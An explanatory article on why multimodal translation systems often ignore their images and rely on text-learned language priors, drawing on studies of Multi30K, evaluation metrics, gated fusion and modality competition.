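# Language priors in multimodal translation: why models that receive an image may translate from text habits instead

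## Translating with an image, and what a language prior is

The English word *glasses* has two everyday translations into French: *verres* for drinking vessels and *lunettes* for spectacles. A sentence such as "He put his glasses on the table" could mean either, but a translator could see which is meant from a photograph of the table. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) uses this word to show what a picture can add to machine translation.

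Multimodal machine translation (MMT) is the task of translating a sentence with the help of an accompanying image. The image is meant to resolve ambiguities in the text, but Futeral and colleagues note that systems have often ignored it. When a sentence is ambiguous, such a system chooses the translation that was most frequent in its training data. For example, if *lunettes* (eyeglasses) appeared more often than *verres* (drinking glasses), the system translates "glasses" into French as *lunettes* even when the photograph shows wine glasses.

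### The task as a probability

Let x stand for the source sentence, v for the image and y for the translation. A text-only system, which receives the sentence and no image, estimates p(y | x), the probability of each possible translation given the sentence. Nobody can list every possible French sentence, so the system works word by word. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, gives the factorisation that neural translation systems share:

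p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the source sentence and the translated words so far. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its words in context. The second part, the decoder, generates the translation from those vectors one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next.

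A multimodal system instead estimates p(y | x, v), which is the same product with the image v added to the conditions of every factor. Older systems typically pass the image through an image-recognition network and add the resulting vectors to the encoder or the decoder. A vision-language model is a large language model that also accepts images and that users can prompt to translate. It turns the image into a series of vectors that run through the same layers as the words of the prompt. In both cases, each next-word probability can depend on the image and on two pieces of text, the source sentence and the words already written.

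The text-only and the multimodal probabilities are not independent of each other. Average p(y | x, v) over all the images that could accompany a sentence, weight each image by how often it goes with that sentence, and the result is p(y | x):

p(y | x) = Σᵥ p(v | x) · p(y | x, v)

Suppose that nine in ten of the photographs paired with "He put his glasses on the table" show spectacles and the rest show tumblers. Given the photograph, the probability of *lunettes* is 1 if it shows spectacles and 0 if it shows tumblers. Without it, the best possible estimate is 0.9 for *lunettes* and 0.1 for *verres*. A text-only system that has learned its data perfectly and always writes the most likely word will therefore write *lunettes* every time and be right nine times in ten.

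### Prior, shortcut and grounding

The language prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to target words from text alone, learned from training data. In the example, these are 0.9 and 0.1. A model needs this prior because text determines most of the words in most sentences, and without it the model could not write grammatical French. The prior also depends on the words the decoder has already written. If the French sentence began "Il a mis ses…", spectacles would become even more likely, because *mettre ses lunettes* is the usual French for putting on one's glasses.

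In vision-language models, the prior has a second, much larger source. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) define the prior as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text in their study of large vision-language models (LVLMs), *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*. They trace it to the fact that the language model inside was trained on far more text than the whole system was on images, and that the text was far more varied. In their usual example, a model shown a photograph of a green banana and asked what colour it is may answer "yellow".

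A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training data without using the evidence the task calls for. In multimodal translation, the model's estimate of p(y | x, v) collapses to p(y | x), so the model assigns the same probabilities with the photograph as it would without it.

The two are not always equal because of a fault, though. For a caption like "A dog runs along the beach", even a perfect system would give much the same French with or without the picture, since the picture adds nothing that the translation needs. The collapse causes errors in image-dependent sentences, where the image can settle the correct translation but the text cannot. It can also be partial. A photograph of tumblers might raise the probability of *verres* from 0.1 to 0.4. The network has then made some use of the image, but *lunettes* is still more likely, so the user sees the same translation as before.

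A translation choice is grounded if it depends on what the image shows and would change if the image showed something else relevant. A single translation can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what the system would write for a different image. For example, two systems might both correctly write *lunettes* for a photograph of spectacles. If the photograph is replaced with one of tumblers, one system might switch to *verres* while the other writes *lunettes* again, as it would for any photograph. The second system's first answer was therefore correct but ungrounded, because the frequent word happened to be right. With the invented numbers above, the frequent word is right nine times in ten, so a high share of correct translations is weak evidence that a system uses its images.

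The word "relevant" matters in that definition because a system can respond to irrelevant details of an image. If its choice of noun changes with the colour of the tablecloth, the choice depends on the image but isn't grounded. A grounded translation can also be wrong. For example, a system might mistake a pair of lenses in the photograph for two tumblers and therefore write *verres*.

Removing the image is a weaker check than replacing it. Without a photograph, even a system that does use its images will fall back on *lunettes*, because that is the best guess from text. If the photograph showed spectacles, the answer is the same with and without it, and the comparison wrongly suggests that the system ignored the image. Long and colleagues do sort questions by whether removing the image changes a model's answer, but only as a proxy. They also run each question with and without the image and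 measure how far apart the network's internal vectors are at each layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, the gap widens sharply at around layers 18 to 20 for questions whose answer depends on the image, and much less for the others. On a benchmark that requires visual reasoning, the average gap from that point onward had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers, compared with 0.15 for the earlier layers. So an image can be present in a network for many layers before it has much effect on the answer. They concede that the prior itself is a hidden property with no gold-standard measurement.

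### The same problem in visual question answering

Researchers met this problem early in visual question answering, where a system receives an image and a question about it. In *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues found that a network which saw only the question answered about 50% correctly, against about 58% for their best network with the image. People who saw only the question managed about 41%, so the network had presumably picked up habits of the dataset that go beyond common sense. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". They argued that the answers had to vary for each question, because if they were balanced only across the whole dataset, a question's opening words would still give the answer away. They therefore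 showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system that sees only the question cannot get both images in such a pair right. On the balanced data, the question-only network fell from 48% to 41%, and the winner of the field's 2016 challenge fell from 60% to 54%. Another network, trained on the old data, gave the same answer to both images in 60% of pairs, and training on the balanced data lowered that only to 49%.

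Translation is, if anything, a harder case than answering questions about pictures. Most such questions need the picture, at least in principle, but a translation system that never uses its images loses much less accuracy, because most of a translation follows from the source sentence.

### Multi30K

Much of the research on multimodal translation uses one dataset, *Multi30K*. Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016) built it from Flickr30K, a collection of 31,014 photographs from photo-sharing websites with English captions. They paid professional translators, who did not see the photographs, to translate one caption per photograph into German. A typical entry pairs a photograph with the caption "Brick layers constructing a wall" and the translation "Maurer bauen eine Wand". They also collected 155,070 German descriptions that other people wrote directly from the photographs. These are not translations,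 and they often mention different details from the English captions.

French translations and new test data followed a year later, according to *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017), the report on a competition between research groups. Czech translations came after that. The usual split is 29,000 captions for training, 1,014 for development and 1,000 for testing. That is tiny for machine translation. Futeral and colleagues used 25.6 million sentence pairs without images just to prepare their English–French model.

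### BLEU, METEOR and COMET

Three automatic scores recur in the literature, each comparing a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU, from 2002, calculates the proportion of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for each sequence length, usually from one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these proportions and penalises output that is too short.

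*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) introduces a metric meant to fix some of BLEU's weaknesses. The metric matches individual words, including those that share a stem or are synonyms, and gives most weight to recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. It lowers the score if the matching words are scattered or out of order. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version with paraphrase tables for languages such as French and German.

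*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a model trained to predict human judgements of translation quality. It passes the source sentence, the output and the reference through a multilingual language model. On English–German output from 2019, its best version reached a rank correlation of 0.43 with human preferences, compared with 0.25 for BLEU.

Suppose the reference is "Il a posé ses lunettes sur la table" and a system writes *verres* for *lunettes*. Seven of eight words match, as do five of seven word pairs, three of six triples and one of five sequences of four, so BLEU comes to 0.50. Another system gets the spectacles right but writes *mis* for *posé*, which is harmless. Its BLEU is 0.59. The gap between a wrong object and a harmless variant is nine points, and it exists only because *lunettes* stands nearer the middle of the sentence than *posé* does. METEOR's 2005 formula gives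 both sentences 0.86 if neither swap counts as a synonym. (The sum is only an illustration, since BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where one wrong noun nearly vanishes among thousands of words.)

Denkowski and Lavie build METEOR's paraphrase tables by treating two phrases as paraphrases if they translate the same foreign phrase. *Verres* and *lunettes* both translate "glasses", so the tables may well list them as equivalents. METEOR would then give partial credit for choosing the wrong one, which is the error that the image should prevent.

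BLEU remains in wide use despite its known limits, according to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese–English translation. COMET agrees better with human judgments, but it may not distinguish well between translations that are all good. Large language models are now also used as judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that they did well at ranking whole systems in the 2025 round of the field's main evaluation campaign, but that metrics using a reference translation were still better at judging single sentences.

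BLEU, METEOR and COMET do not take the image as input. Its content can affect their scores only if the person who wrote the reference translation chose the word that fits the image.

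## Why the training data seldom reward looking at the image

A reference translation contains the word that fits the photograph only if the translator saw the photograph or guessed correctly. The translators who wrote Multi30K's 29,000 German training captions did not see the photographs, so they had to guess.

### Who saw the photographs

Elliott and colleagues withheld the photographs from the translators so that the task would resemble ordinary translation as closely as possible and stay distinct from the independent German descriptions. Their examples include a mistake that probably resulted from this. One caption describes a girl on her phone "gliding slowly down the street". She is on skates, but the translator wrote *entlangschwebt* ("floats along").

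Accounts differ on whether translators into the other languages saw the images. *Vision Matters When It Should* (Li, Ataman and Sennrich, 2021) describes all of Multi30K, including the French and Czech, as translated without images. The organisers of the competitions that used the data give a different account on the 2018 *Shared Task* page of WMT, a machine translation conference. They say that only the German training set was translated entirely without images. The 2016 German development and test translations were also first made without them, but a second translator later corrected these against the photographs.

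*Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* reports that the 12 crowd workers who wrote the French translations saw the caption, the photograph and a suggested machine translation. They did not simply copy the suggestion, since more than 40% of the words differ. *Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Barrault, Bougares and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 15 students and teachers who wrote the Czech translations saw the caption and the photograph. The organisers collected the translations themselves and their reports agree, so their account is the more reliable one.

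Li and colleagues explain that German uses *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for one outside, and they find that the German references do not always match the photographs. They don't count how often this happens. The caption about brick layers, in which the translator used *Wand*, may be an example, because another caption for the same photograph mentions scaffolding and red brick. Training would penalise a system that recognised the brickwork and wrote *Mauer*.

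### How often the image matters

Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018), in *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, asked a professional translator to check the 2016 German reference translations while looking at the photographs, and to correct errors but leave the style alone. The translator changed 13.8% of the 1,000 test sentences and 6.1% of the 1,014 development sentences. It isn't clear why the two figures differ so much, though the translator had the impression that the test set contained more errors.

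In the test set, only 37% of these edits concerned an ambiguity in the English. Most of those were word choices, such as when children "playing football" were playing the American game. A few corrected gender, such as changing *Baseballspieler* to *Baseballspielerin* for a female player. Another 28% of the edits dealt with English captions that were wrong or too vague, 25% corrected other translation errors, and 10% improved wording that was too literal. If each changed sentence contained one edit, ambiguity led to a correction in about 5% of the test sentences and 2.6% of the development sentences.

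Futeral and colleagues found much lower figures for French. They looked up every noun and verb in WordNet, a database of English word senses, and judged each sentence by hand. They counted a sentence as image-dependent only if several senses fitted the text and the image could show which one was meant. That left 21 of the 1,000 sentences in the 2016 test set (2.1%), 20 of the 1,000 in the 2017 set (2.0%) and 6 of the 461 in a set called Ambiguous COCO (1.3%).

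The last figure is surprising, because the organisers built Ambiguous COCO around 56 English verbs with several senses. One is "pass", which requires *dépasse* in French when a man on a motorcycle is "passing another vehicle" and *traverse* when a train is "passing over the water on a bridge". But a translator can tell these senses apart without a photograph, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. The German translations use *fährt* for both, so whether a word is ambiguous depends on the target language.

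The 13.8% and the 2.1% refer to the same 1,000 English captions. Part of the gap comes from errors that Frank and colleagues' translator also corrected, and part from what counts as a separate meaning. The translator changed *Mantel* (a long coat) to *Jacke* (a jacket) after seeing the photograph, but "coat" hardly has two dictionary senses in that caption. The same is true of "baseball player", although a translator into German or French has to choose a gender. A count based on WordNet senses probably misses such cases.

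The post-editing figure also leaves out ambiguous sentences where the translator's original guess was right, because those needed no change. In the earlier example, where nine photographs out of ten show spectacles, a translator who always wrote *lunettes* would need correcting in only one ambiguous sentence out of ten. The true share of ambiguous sentences could therefore be higher than 13.8%.

Looser criteria give even higher figures. Frank and colleagues asked the German translator of the 2017 test sets to note after each sentence whether the image had been "needed" for any reason. The translator said yes for 20% of the ordinary captions and 49% of those in Ambiguous COCO. No comparison group worked without images, so some of these translations might have been the same without them. Barrault and colleagues instead used the translations in Multi30K to list English words that have several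 German translations with different meanings. After translation students cleaned the list, it had 745 words, which occur 53,868 times in about 30,000 captions. That is nearly two per caption, but the count doesn't exclude words whose meaning is clear from the rest of the caption.

| What counts | Data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word has several translations in the corpus | German training and development sets | nearly 2 per caption | Barrault and colleagues |
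| The translator felt the image was needed | German, 2017 test set | 20% | Frank and colleagues |
| The same | German, Ambiguous COCO | 49% | Frank and colleagues |
| The translator made a correction after seeing the image | German, 2016 test set | 13.8% | Frank and colleagues |
| Several senses fit the text and the image settles which | French, 2016 test set | 2.1% | Futeral and colleagues |
| The same | French, 2017 test set | 2.0% | Futeral and colleagues |
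| The same | French, Ambiguous COCO | 1.3% | Futeral and colleagues |

For a system that has to decide when to use an image, it is more useful to identify sentences whose ambiguity the text leaves unresolved than all sentences with ambiguous words. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* with 3,053 English sentences for translation into Chinese. They distinguish sentences without ambiguity ("The speed limit is 30"), sentences whose own words resolve it ("He sat on the bank of the river") and sentences that need the image ("He is holding a bat"). Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, translated the test sentences with and without the images. The image raised the COMET score from 82.79 to 86.85 for sentences that needed it, but only from 87.31 to 87.45 for those that resolved their own ambiguity and from 89.19 to 89.51 for unambiguous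 ones.

An ambiguous word is a poor sign that a sentence needs its image. Wang and colleagues used a simple list of ambiguous words to decide which sentences needed their images. This method selected 69% of the sentences whose text already resolved the ambiguity, but only 48% of those that needed the image. The two kinds of sentence aren't always easy to tell apart, though. Two large language models labeled whether the text was sufficient, and their labels matched only 79% of the time. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how common each kind is in ordinary text, because most of it comes from collections that other researchers built to contain ambiguity.

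### What the image is worth in training

The training objective quantifies how little a system gains by looking at the image. Training lowers the network's loss, which for each word of the reference translation is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to that word, measured in bits. A word with probability ½ adds one bit to the loss, and a word with probability 1 adds nothing.

The lowest average loss that a text-only system can reach is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the translation that remains once the sentence is known. With the image as well, the minimum is H(Y | X, V). The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

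I(Y; V | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V)

This is the most that a system which already makes perfect use of the text can gain from the image.

Suppose that 2% of sentences are image-dependent, and that each of them contains one choice between two translations that are equally likely given the text alone. A perfect text-only system loses one bit on each such choice, and the image would save that bit. The image would therefore save an average of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per sentence, or about 0.0017 bits per word at 12 words per sentence.

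Uneven choices carry less information. A choice with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, like the one between *lunettes* and *verres*, carries 0.47 bits, which lowers the average to about 0.009 bits a sentence. With even choices and the 5% from the German corrections instead of 2%, the average is still only 0.05 bits a sentence.

A system that gives every correct word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 12 bits on a 12-word sentence, 600 times the 0.02 bits that the image could save. Raising each probability to 0.5006 would save as much as the image, and almost any small improvement in handling text would save more. The few useful examples also offer little variety. Two per cent of the training set would be 580 captions, and Futeral and colleagues note that most of the ambiguities they found in the test sets are similar and involve only a few words.

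By this measure, the image adds nothing in the German training set. The translators saw only the caption, so once the caption is known, the photograph cannot help predict what they wrote. If a photograph of an indoor wall and one of an outdoor wall had the same caption, the translator would have been equally likely to write *Wand* for both.

The calculation assumes a system that already makes perfect use of the text, which no real system does. If the word "accordion" appears only twice in the training data, a photograph of one might help the network translate the word. But more text would help in the same way, and the network still wouldn't learn to choose between two meanings.

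Different training data can lead models to use the image. Li and colleagues machine-translated English captions into Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender, and trained two kinds of multimodal network to translate them back. Both networks came to rely on the images.

Newer training data for vision-language models also contain many examples that hardly need the image. *VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the image helps with each example by subtracting a model's loss with the image from its loss without it. The paper applies this method to LLaVA-665K, a collection of more than 600,000 questions and instructions about images. An example that asked what was at certain coordinates in a picture scored 3.47, while one that included a question about the size of a cow's horn scored 0.21. Another scored −1.21 because its answers contradicted the picture. Training on the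 highest-scoring 15% of examples within each type of question gave 100.2% of the full collection's performance, averaged over ten benchmarks. Much of the rest therefore added little, although some of it may have been unnecessary for other reasons, such as repetition.

### Text other than captions

Multi30K's sentences are short, simple descriptions of a single photograph, so its results may not carry over to other text. For *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Long, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore also trained English–German systems on news, Bible verses and United Nations documents. These texts come without photographs, so they generated five search queries from each sentence and took the first image Bing returned for each query. They also trained systems with blank images and with unrelated ones. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores, and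 its last column shows how many of 1,000 hand-checked sentences had received mostly or half unsuitable images.

| Text | Text-only | Blank images | Unrelated images | Retrieved images | Half or more unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | 33.70 | 37.79 | 37.65 | 38.43 | 61 |
| Global Voices (news) | 9.22 | 9.46 | 9.29 | 9.81 | 228 |
| WMT 2016 (news) | 7.99 | 8.31 | 8.11 | 8.41 | 685 |
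| Bible | 35.23 | 35.39 | 35.31 | 35.42 | 761 |
| UN documents | 39.49 | 39.52 | 39.48 | 39.53 | 663 |

On Multi30K, the system with retrieved images beats the text-only system by 4.7 points, but it still gains 4.1 points when the images are blank. Most of the gain must come from differences between the two networks other than the images' content. Compared with blank images, retrieved images add 0.6 points on Multi30K, 0.4 on Global Voices and 0.1 or less on the other three.

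Long, Tang and colleagues conclude that images usually help, and that they help more when they match the text. Filtering out poorly matching images and image regions raised the BLEU score on the Bible data by almost a point, to 36.38, but raised the Multi30K score by only 0.08. They also tried replacing the images with example sentences that contained the same search terms. On Multi30K, the sentences scored higher than the images, at 39.13, and using both gave 38.55.

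That result is less surprising given that the images were found by searching for words from the source sentence. They could not add anything about the particular scene the writer had in mind. A search for "glasses" returns the same pictures whether the writer meant spectacles or tumblers. The experiment therefore can't show how much a system would gain from the photograph a newspaper printed with an article.

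In *The case for evaluating multimodal translation models on text datasets*, Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues (2024) argue for testing on ordinary text for a different reason, which is that a multimodal system should be able to translate it too. They took a multimodal network trained only on Multi30K and tested it on English–German news, attaching random photographs because the news had none. Its BLEU fell from 42.0 on the 2016 Multi30K test set to 1.3 on news from 2019 and 0.6 on news from 2020. The random photographs can't explain the fall, because the network also scored 42.0 on Multi30K when they replaced the real ones. A strong text-only system scored 40.7 on the same captions, 40.6 on the 2019 news and 36.2 on the 2020 news.

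The news sentences are much longer, averaging 34 words in the 2020 set compared with 12 in Multi30K. About 5,280 of the 8,200 different words in the 2020 news set never occur in Multi30K's training captions, compared with only 140 of 1,890 in the 2016 caption test. A network can therefore do well on Multi30K by learning a small, repetitive kind of English, even if it ignores the image and isn't much use as a translator.

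News tests can't show whether a system uses images, so Vijayan and colleagues recommend combining them with Multi30K and a purpose-built set of ambiguous sentences. On that set, the network that scored 42.0 on Multi30K chose the right translation 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

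## How a network learns to shut the image out

A Multi30K photograph adds little information to the text, and whether a network learns to use that information depends on where the image enters the network and how training changes that connection.

### Five ways to feed in an image

The image-recognition network, often ResNet-50, outputs either one vector for the whole picture or a grid of vectors for its regions. The designs differ in how they use these vectors.

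Early multimodal systems used recurrent networks, whose decoder carries a vector called its state from word to word and updates it each time. Caglayan, Aransa and colleagues (2017), in *LIUM-CVC Submissions for WMT17 Multimodal Translation Task*, set the first state from the image:

h₀ = tanh(W · V)

V is the image vector, W is a matrix of learned weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The image enters only once, so its influence can fade as the decoder updates its state.

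Calixto, Liu and Campbell (2017), in *Incorporating Global Visual Features into Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, also tried supplying the image again at every word. That network overfitted, fitting the training captions but failing on new ones, and scored only 3.8 BLEU on the Multi30K test set. It may have overfitted because each training photograph came with a single German translation, so the network could memorise the pairs.

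Another design multiplies word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, by a vector computed from the image. In one version, Caglayan and colleagues replaced each target word's embedding y with y ⊙ tanh(W · V), where V contains the image features, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. A given photograph multiplies every word's embedding by the same factors, whether the word is *lunettes* ("glasses") or *sur* ("on").

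Attention to image regions is more selective. Caglayan and colleagues used a 14 × 14 grid of 196 regions. Before each word, the network scores every region against the decoder's state, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the region vectors. In principle, most of the weight could fall on the glasses when the decoder reaches the word for them. But because the weights must sum to 1, the decoder receives some mixture of regions even for words that don't need the picture, and later layers have to learn to discount it.

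These systems ranked first in the 2017 competition, but how they used the image made surprisingly little difference. On the 2016 English–French test set, systems that used the image to set the first state, multiply source words or multiply target words scored 54.5, 54.6 and 54.7 BLEU respectively, averaged over five training runs. Attention to regions scored 53.5, and the text-only system scored 52.5. For German, the text-only system scored 38.1 and attention to regions only 37.0. If the French gains came from the content of the photographs, one would expect such different ways of connecting the image to produce more varied scores.

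Gated addition multiplies the image vector by a learned number, the gate, and adds the result to the text vectors. *The MeMAD Submission to the WMT18 Multimodal Translation Task* (2018) describes gates in both the encoder and the decoder that are open when training begins. Removing the visual features from the finished system raised its BLEU score on one test set from 45.52 to 45.59 and changed the scores on two others by less than 0.1.

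The remaining design puts image and text into one sequence. Calixto and colleagues converted the image vector to the size of a word embedding and placed it before the first source word, or at both ends of the sentence. *OmniFusion* (2025) similarly places a series of vectors from a multimodal model before the source words in a translation model. Vision-language models also process image and text as one sequence. Such a network has no single gate to inspect, because the attention in every layer affects how much of the image reaches the output.

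### Gated fusion, step by step

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, chose gated addition because the gate makes the use of the image measurable. Their network first encodes the source sentence as a table of numbers, H_text, with a row of 128 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). ResNet-50 turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a learned matrix reduces these to 128, written Embed(image). The network then calculates the gate from both:

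Λ = sigmoid(W_Λ · Embed(image) + U_Λ · H_text)

W_Λ and U_Λ are learned matrices. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for a = 0 and approaches 0 as a becomes more negative. Each number in each row has its own gate, so a 12-token sentence has 1,536 of them. The decoder receives

H = H_text + Λ · Embed(image)

where the gate multiplies the image vector number by number. Suppose that one text value is 0.8 and the matching image value is 0.6. With a gate of 0.5, the decoder receives 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. With a gate of 0, it receives 0.8 whatever the photograph shows.

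*On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that takes a weighted average, (1 − λ) · H_text + λ · H_img. Raising λ to open the gate also reduces the weight on the text representation, which is another reason training may keep the gate shut.

Wu and colleagues averaged the gate over all tokens and dimensions and tracked it during training on Multi30K. The average began slightly above 0.5, was about 0.48 after the first pass through the data, and then fell gradually towards zero. After training, it ranged from 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ to 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, depending on the language and test set. They built a second system that retrieves five images to match each sentence and combines them through the same kind of gate. Its averages were between 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

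They suggest that the network relies heavily on images at first, because ResNet-50 is already trained while the text encoder starts with random weights, and that the image matters less as the encoder improves. The later decline fits this account, but the starting value is weak evidence for it. A sigmoid gives about 0.5 when its input is near zero, and small random weights tend to keep the input there, so the gate would start near 0.5 even if the image were useless.

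The formula also suggests why a gate that has closed tends to stay closed. Training adjusts weights according to how much a small change in them would alter the loss. For the gate, this effect is proportional to the sigmoid's slope, Λ(1 − Λ), which is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and about 10⁻¹¹ when the gate is at 10⁻¹¹. When a caption can't be translated without its photograph, the training signal that reaches the gate is therefore about 25 billion times weaker than it would have been at the start. The signal to the matrix that produces Embed(image) is also weakened, because it passes through the gate. Most captions in Multi30K can be translated without the photograph, so the gate may well close before the network has learned anything from the few that can't.

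### Where the extra points come from

The network often scored slightly higher than a text-only one, even though its gate was closed. The table gives BLEU scores for English–German translation from Wu and colleagues. In the last row, the same gated network received random numbers instead of image features.

| System | Parameters | 2016 test set | 2017 test set | Ambiguous COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
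| Large text-only | 49.1 million | 38.33 | 31.36 | 27.54 |
| Small text-only | 2.6 million | 41.02 | 33.36 | 29.88 |
| Gated fusion, images | 2.9 million | 41.96 | 33.59 | 29.04 |
| Gated fusion, noise | 2.9 million | 41.53 | 33.52 | 29.87 |

The large text-only network is a standard size for machine translation, but it overfits 29,000 captions. A text-only network about 20 times smaller scores 2.69 points higher on the 2016 test set, nearly three times the 0.94 points that gated fusion adds. It also beats two multimodal systems from 2020, whose published scores were 39.8 and 39.7. A multimodal system can therefore look good because the text-only model it is compared with is too large for the data.

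Even the 0.94-point gain is doubtful. On the same test set, gated fusion has a lower METEOR score than the small text-only network, at 67.84 against 68.22. On Ambiguous COCO, where images ought to help most, it loses 0.84 BLEU. Chance differences between training runs may also be about as large as the gain. When Caglayan and colleagues trained each of their German systems five times, the standard deviations on the 2016 test set were between 0.3 and 0.9 BLEU, although those were older, recurrent networks.

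Any real gain can't come from the photographs in the test set. With the gate closed, H equals H_text, and the gated network is in effect a text-only Transformer of the same design as the baseline it is compared with. The two differ only in their trained weights, so the images must have changed how the text part of the gated network learned.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One method is to add random noise during training, so the network can't rely on the exact value of any one number and has to find patterns that hold despite the noise. An image vector could have the same effect while the gate is still open, even if it is useless for the translation.

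To test this, they replaced the ResNet-50 features with random numbers from a normal distribution and kept every other setting the same. They did this for gated fusion and two other designs: one that attends to the image in the decoder, and one that learns to predict the image features from the sentence as an extra task. Testing the three designs on two target languages and three test sets gave 18 comparisons. The networks with images beat the text-only network in 14 of them, and the networks with noise beat it in 13. The networks with images scored higher than those with noise in 10 comparisons and lower in 8, with an average difference of less than 0.1 BLEU. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, images would come out ahead in at least 10 of the 18 about 41% of the time.

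Weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights, also helped as much as images did. With a well-chosen penalty, the text-only network matched or beat gated fusion and the attention design in German. The effect also appeared on VaTex, a set of about 130,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs with video clips, so it is not limited to Multi30K's short captions. Weight decay raised the text-only score on VaTex from 35.82 to 36.32, while gated fusion reached 36.06 with the videos and 36.01 with noise.

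The noise test supports the regularisation account well, but it doesn't show when in training the effect occurs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the image helps early, before the gate closes. Removing the image features after the first few passes through the data could have tested this, but they report no such experiment. They also found that the gated network's weights were slightly smaller overall than the text-only network's, at 97.7% of their size with images and 95.2% with noise, as one would expect from regularisation.

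### What a gate near zero proves

For the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, the closed gate is close to conclusive evidence that the image does not affect the translation. The image can reach the decoder only through the product Λ · Embed(image). Neural networks commonly store numbers to about seven digits, and at that precision adding 10⁻¹¹ to 0.8 gives exactly 0.8. Because an average could hide a few open gates, Wu and colleagues also looked for individual gate values above 10⁻¹⁰ and found none in any test set. The probability p(y | x, v) has therefore reduced to p(y | x), so gated fusion scores at chance on ambiguous sentences paired with two different images.

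Gated fusion can still learn to use images. Wu and colleagues replaced frequent content words in the sentences, about 45% of the text, with a blank token and retrained the networks. The average gate value in the gated-fusion network was then 0.047, and the images raised BLEU from 11.39 to 14.79. Gated fusion was also one of the two designs that learned to rely on images in the Turkish experiment by Li, Ataman and Sennrich.

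An open gate is much weaker evidence than a closed one, because a gate measures only how much of a vector gets through, not whether the vector contains anything useful. In the experiment with blanked words, a network that received noise instead of images had an average gate of 0.032, about two thirds as large as with real images, but scored only 11.40, almost the same as the text-only network. The retrieval system had a gate of 0.011 with real images and scored 16.67, the best result of all.

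The image's effect also depends on the size of the image vector, so the gate value alone doesn't measure it. A gate of 0.5 applied to an image value of 0.002 adds 0.001 to the text, as does a gate of 0.001 applied to an image value of 1. Wu and colleagues found this problem in an earlier gated system, UVR-NMT, whose image vector was about a tenth the size of its text vector or smaller. They concluded that its gate values were meaningless because the image had a negligible effect anyway. Conversely, a small gate can still let through a meaningful contribution if the image vector is large, although with a gate of 10⁻¹¹ the vector would have to be implausibly large to matter.

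Values between these extremes are harder to interpret. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) reports an average gate of 0.000781 with matching images and 0.000780 with random ones for translation from English into Indian languages. The gate doesn't respond to whether the image is relevant. But the image vector behind the gate still changes with each image, so the two averages can't by themselves show that the translations ignore the picture.

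A better measure is the ratio of the size of the whole gated term to the size of the text vector. *Beyond Triplet* (2022) uses this ratio for a system that translates product titles from online shops. The system's gate uses tanh instead of a sigmoid, so its values can also be negative. The ratio settled at around 0.15, which the paper takes as a sign that the images are effective. However, in the paper's equations the gated term contains the text vector as well as the image vector, so some of that 0.15 may come from the text. Testing with wrong images lowered the score, which suggests that the content of the images mattered. But the score stayed above that of a text-only network, and *Beyond Triplet* acknowledges that regularisation may explain part of the gain.

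### When one input dominates training

Networks with other kinds of input show a similar imbalance. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements. It had one branch for each input, and the branches exchanged information. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when they cut off the information about depth, but the depth branch lost only 1% when they cut off the information about colour. They propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster and then largely stops learning from the other. As evidence, they report that accuracy on new data improved for three datasets when they adjusted training to balance the two speeds.

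In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for a simplified classifier that processes two inputs separately and adds the results. Under their assumptions, joint training teaches the network to use only one input properly, even though it could have learned either alone. It learns whichever input happens to fit its random starting weights better. Chance matters much less in translation, where the text carries far more information than the image. The network of Wu and colleagues still came to rely on the text, even though its image encoder, ResNet-50, was already trained.

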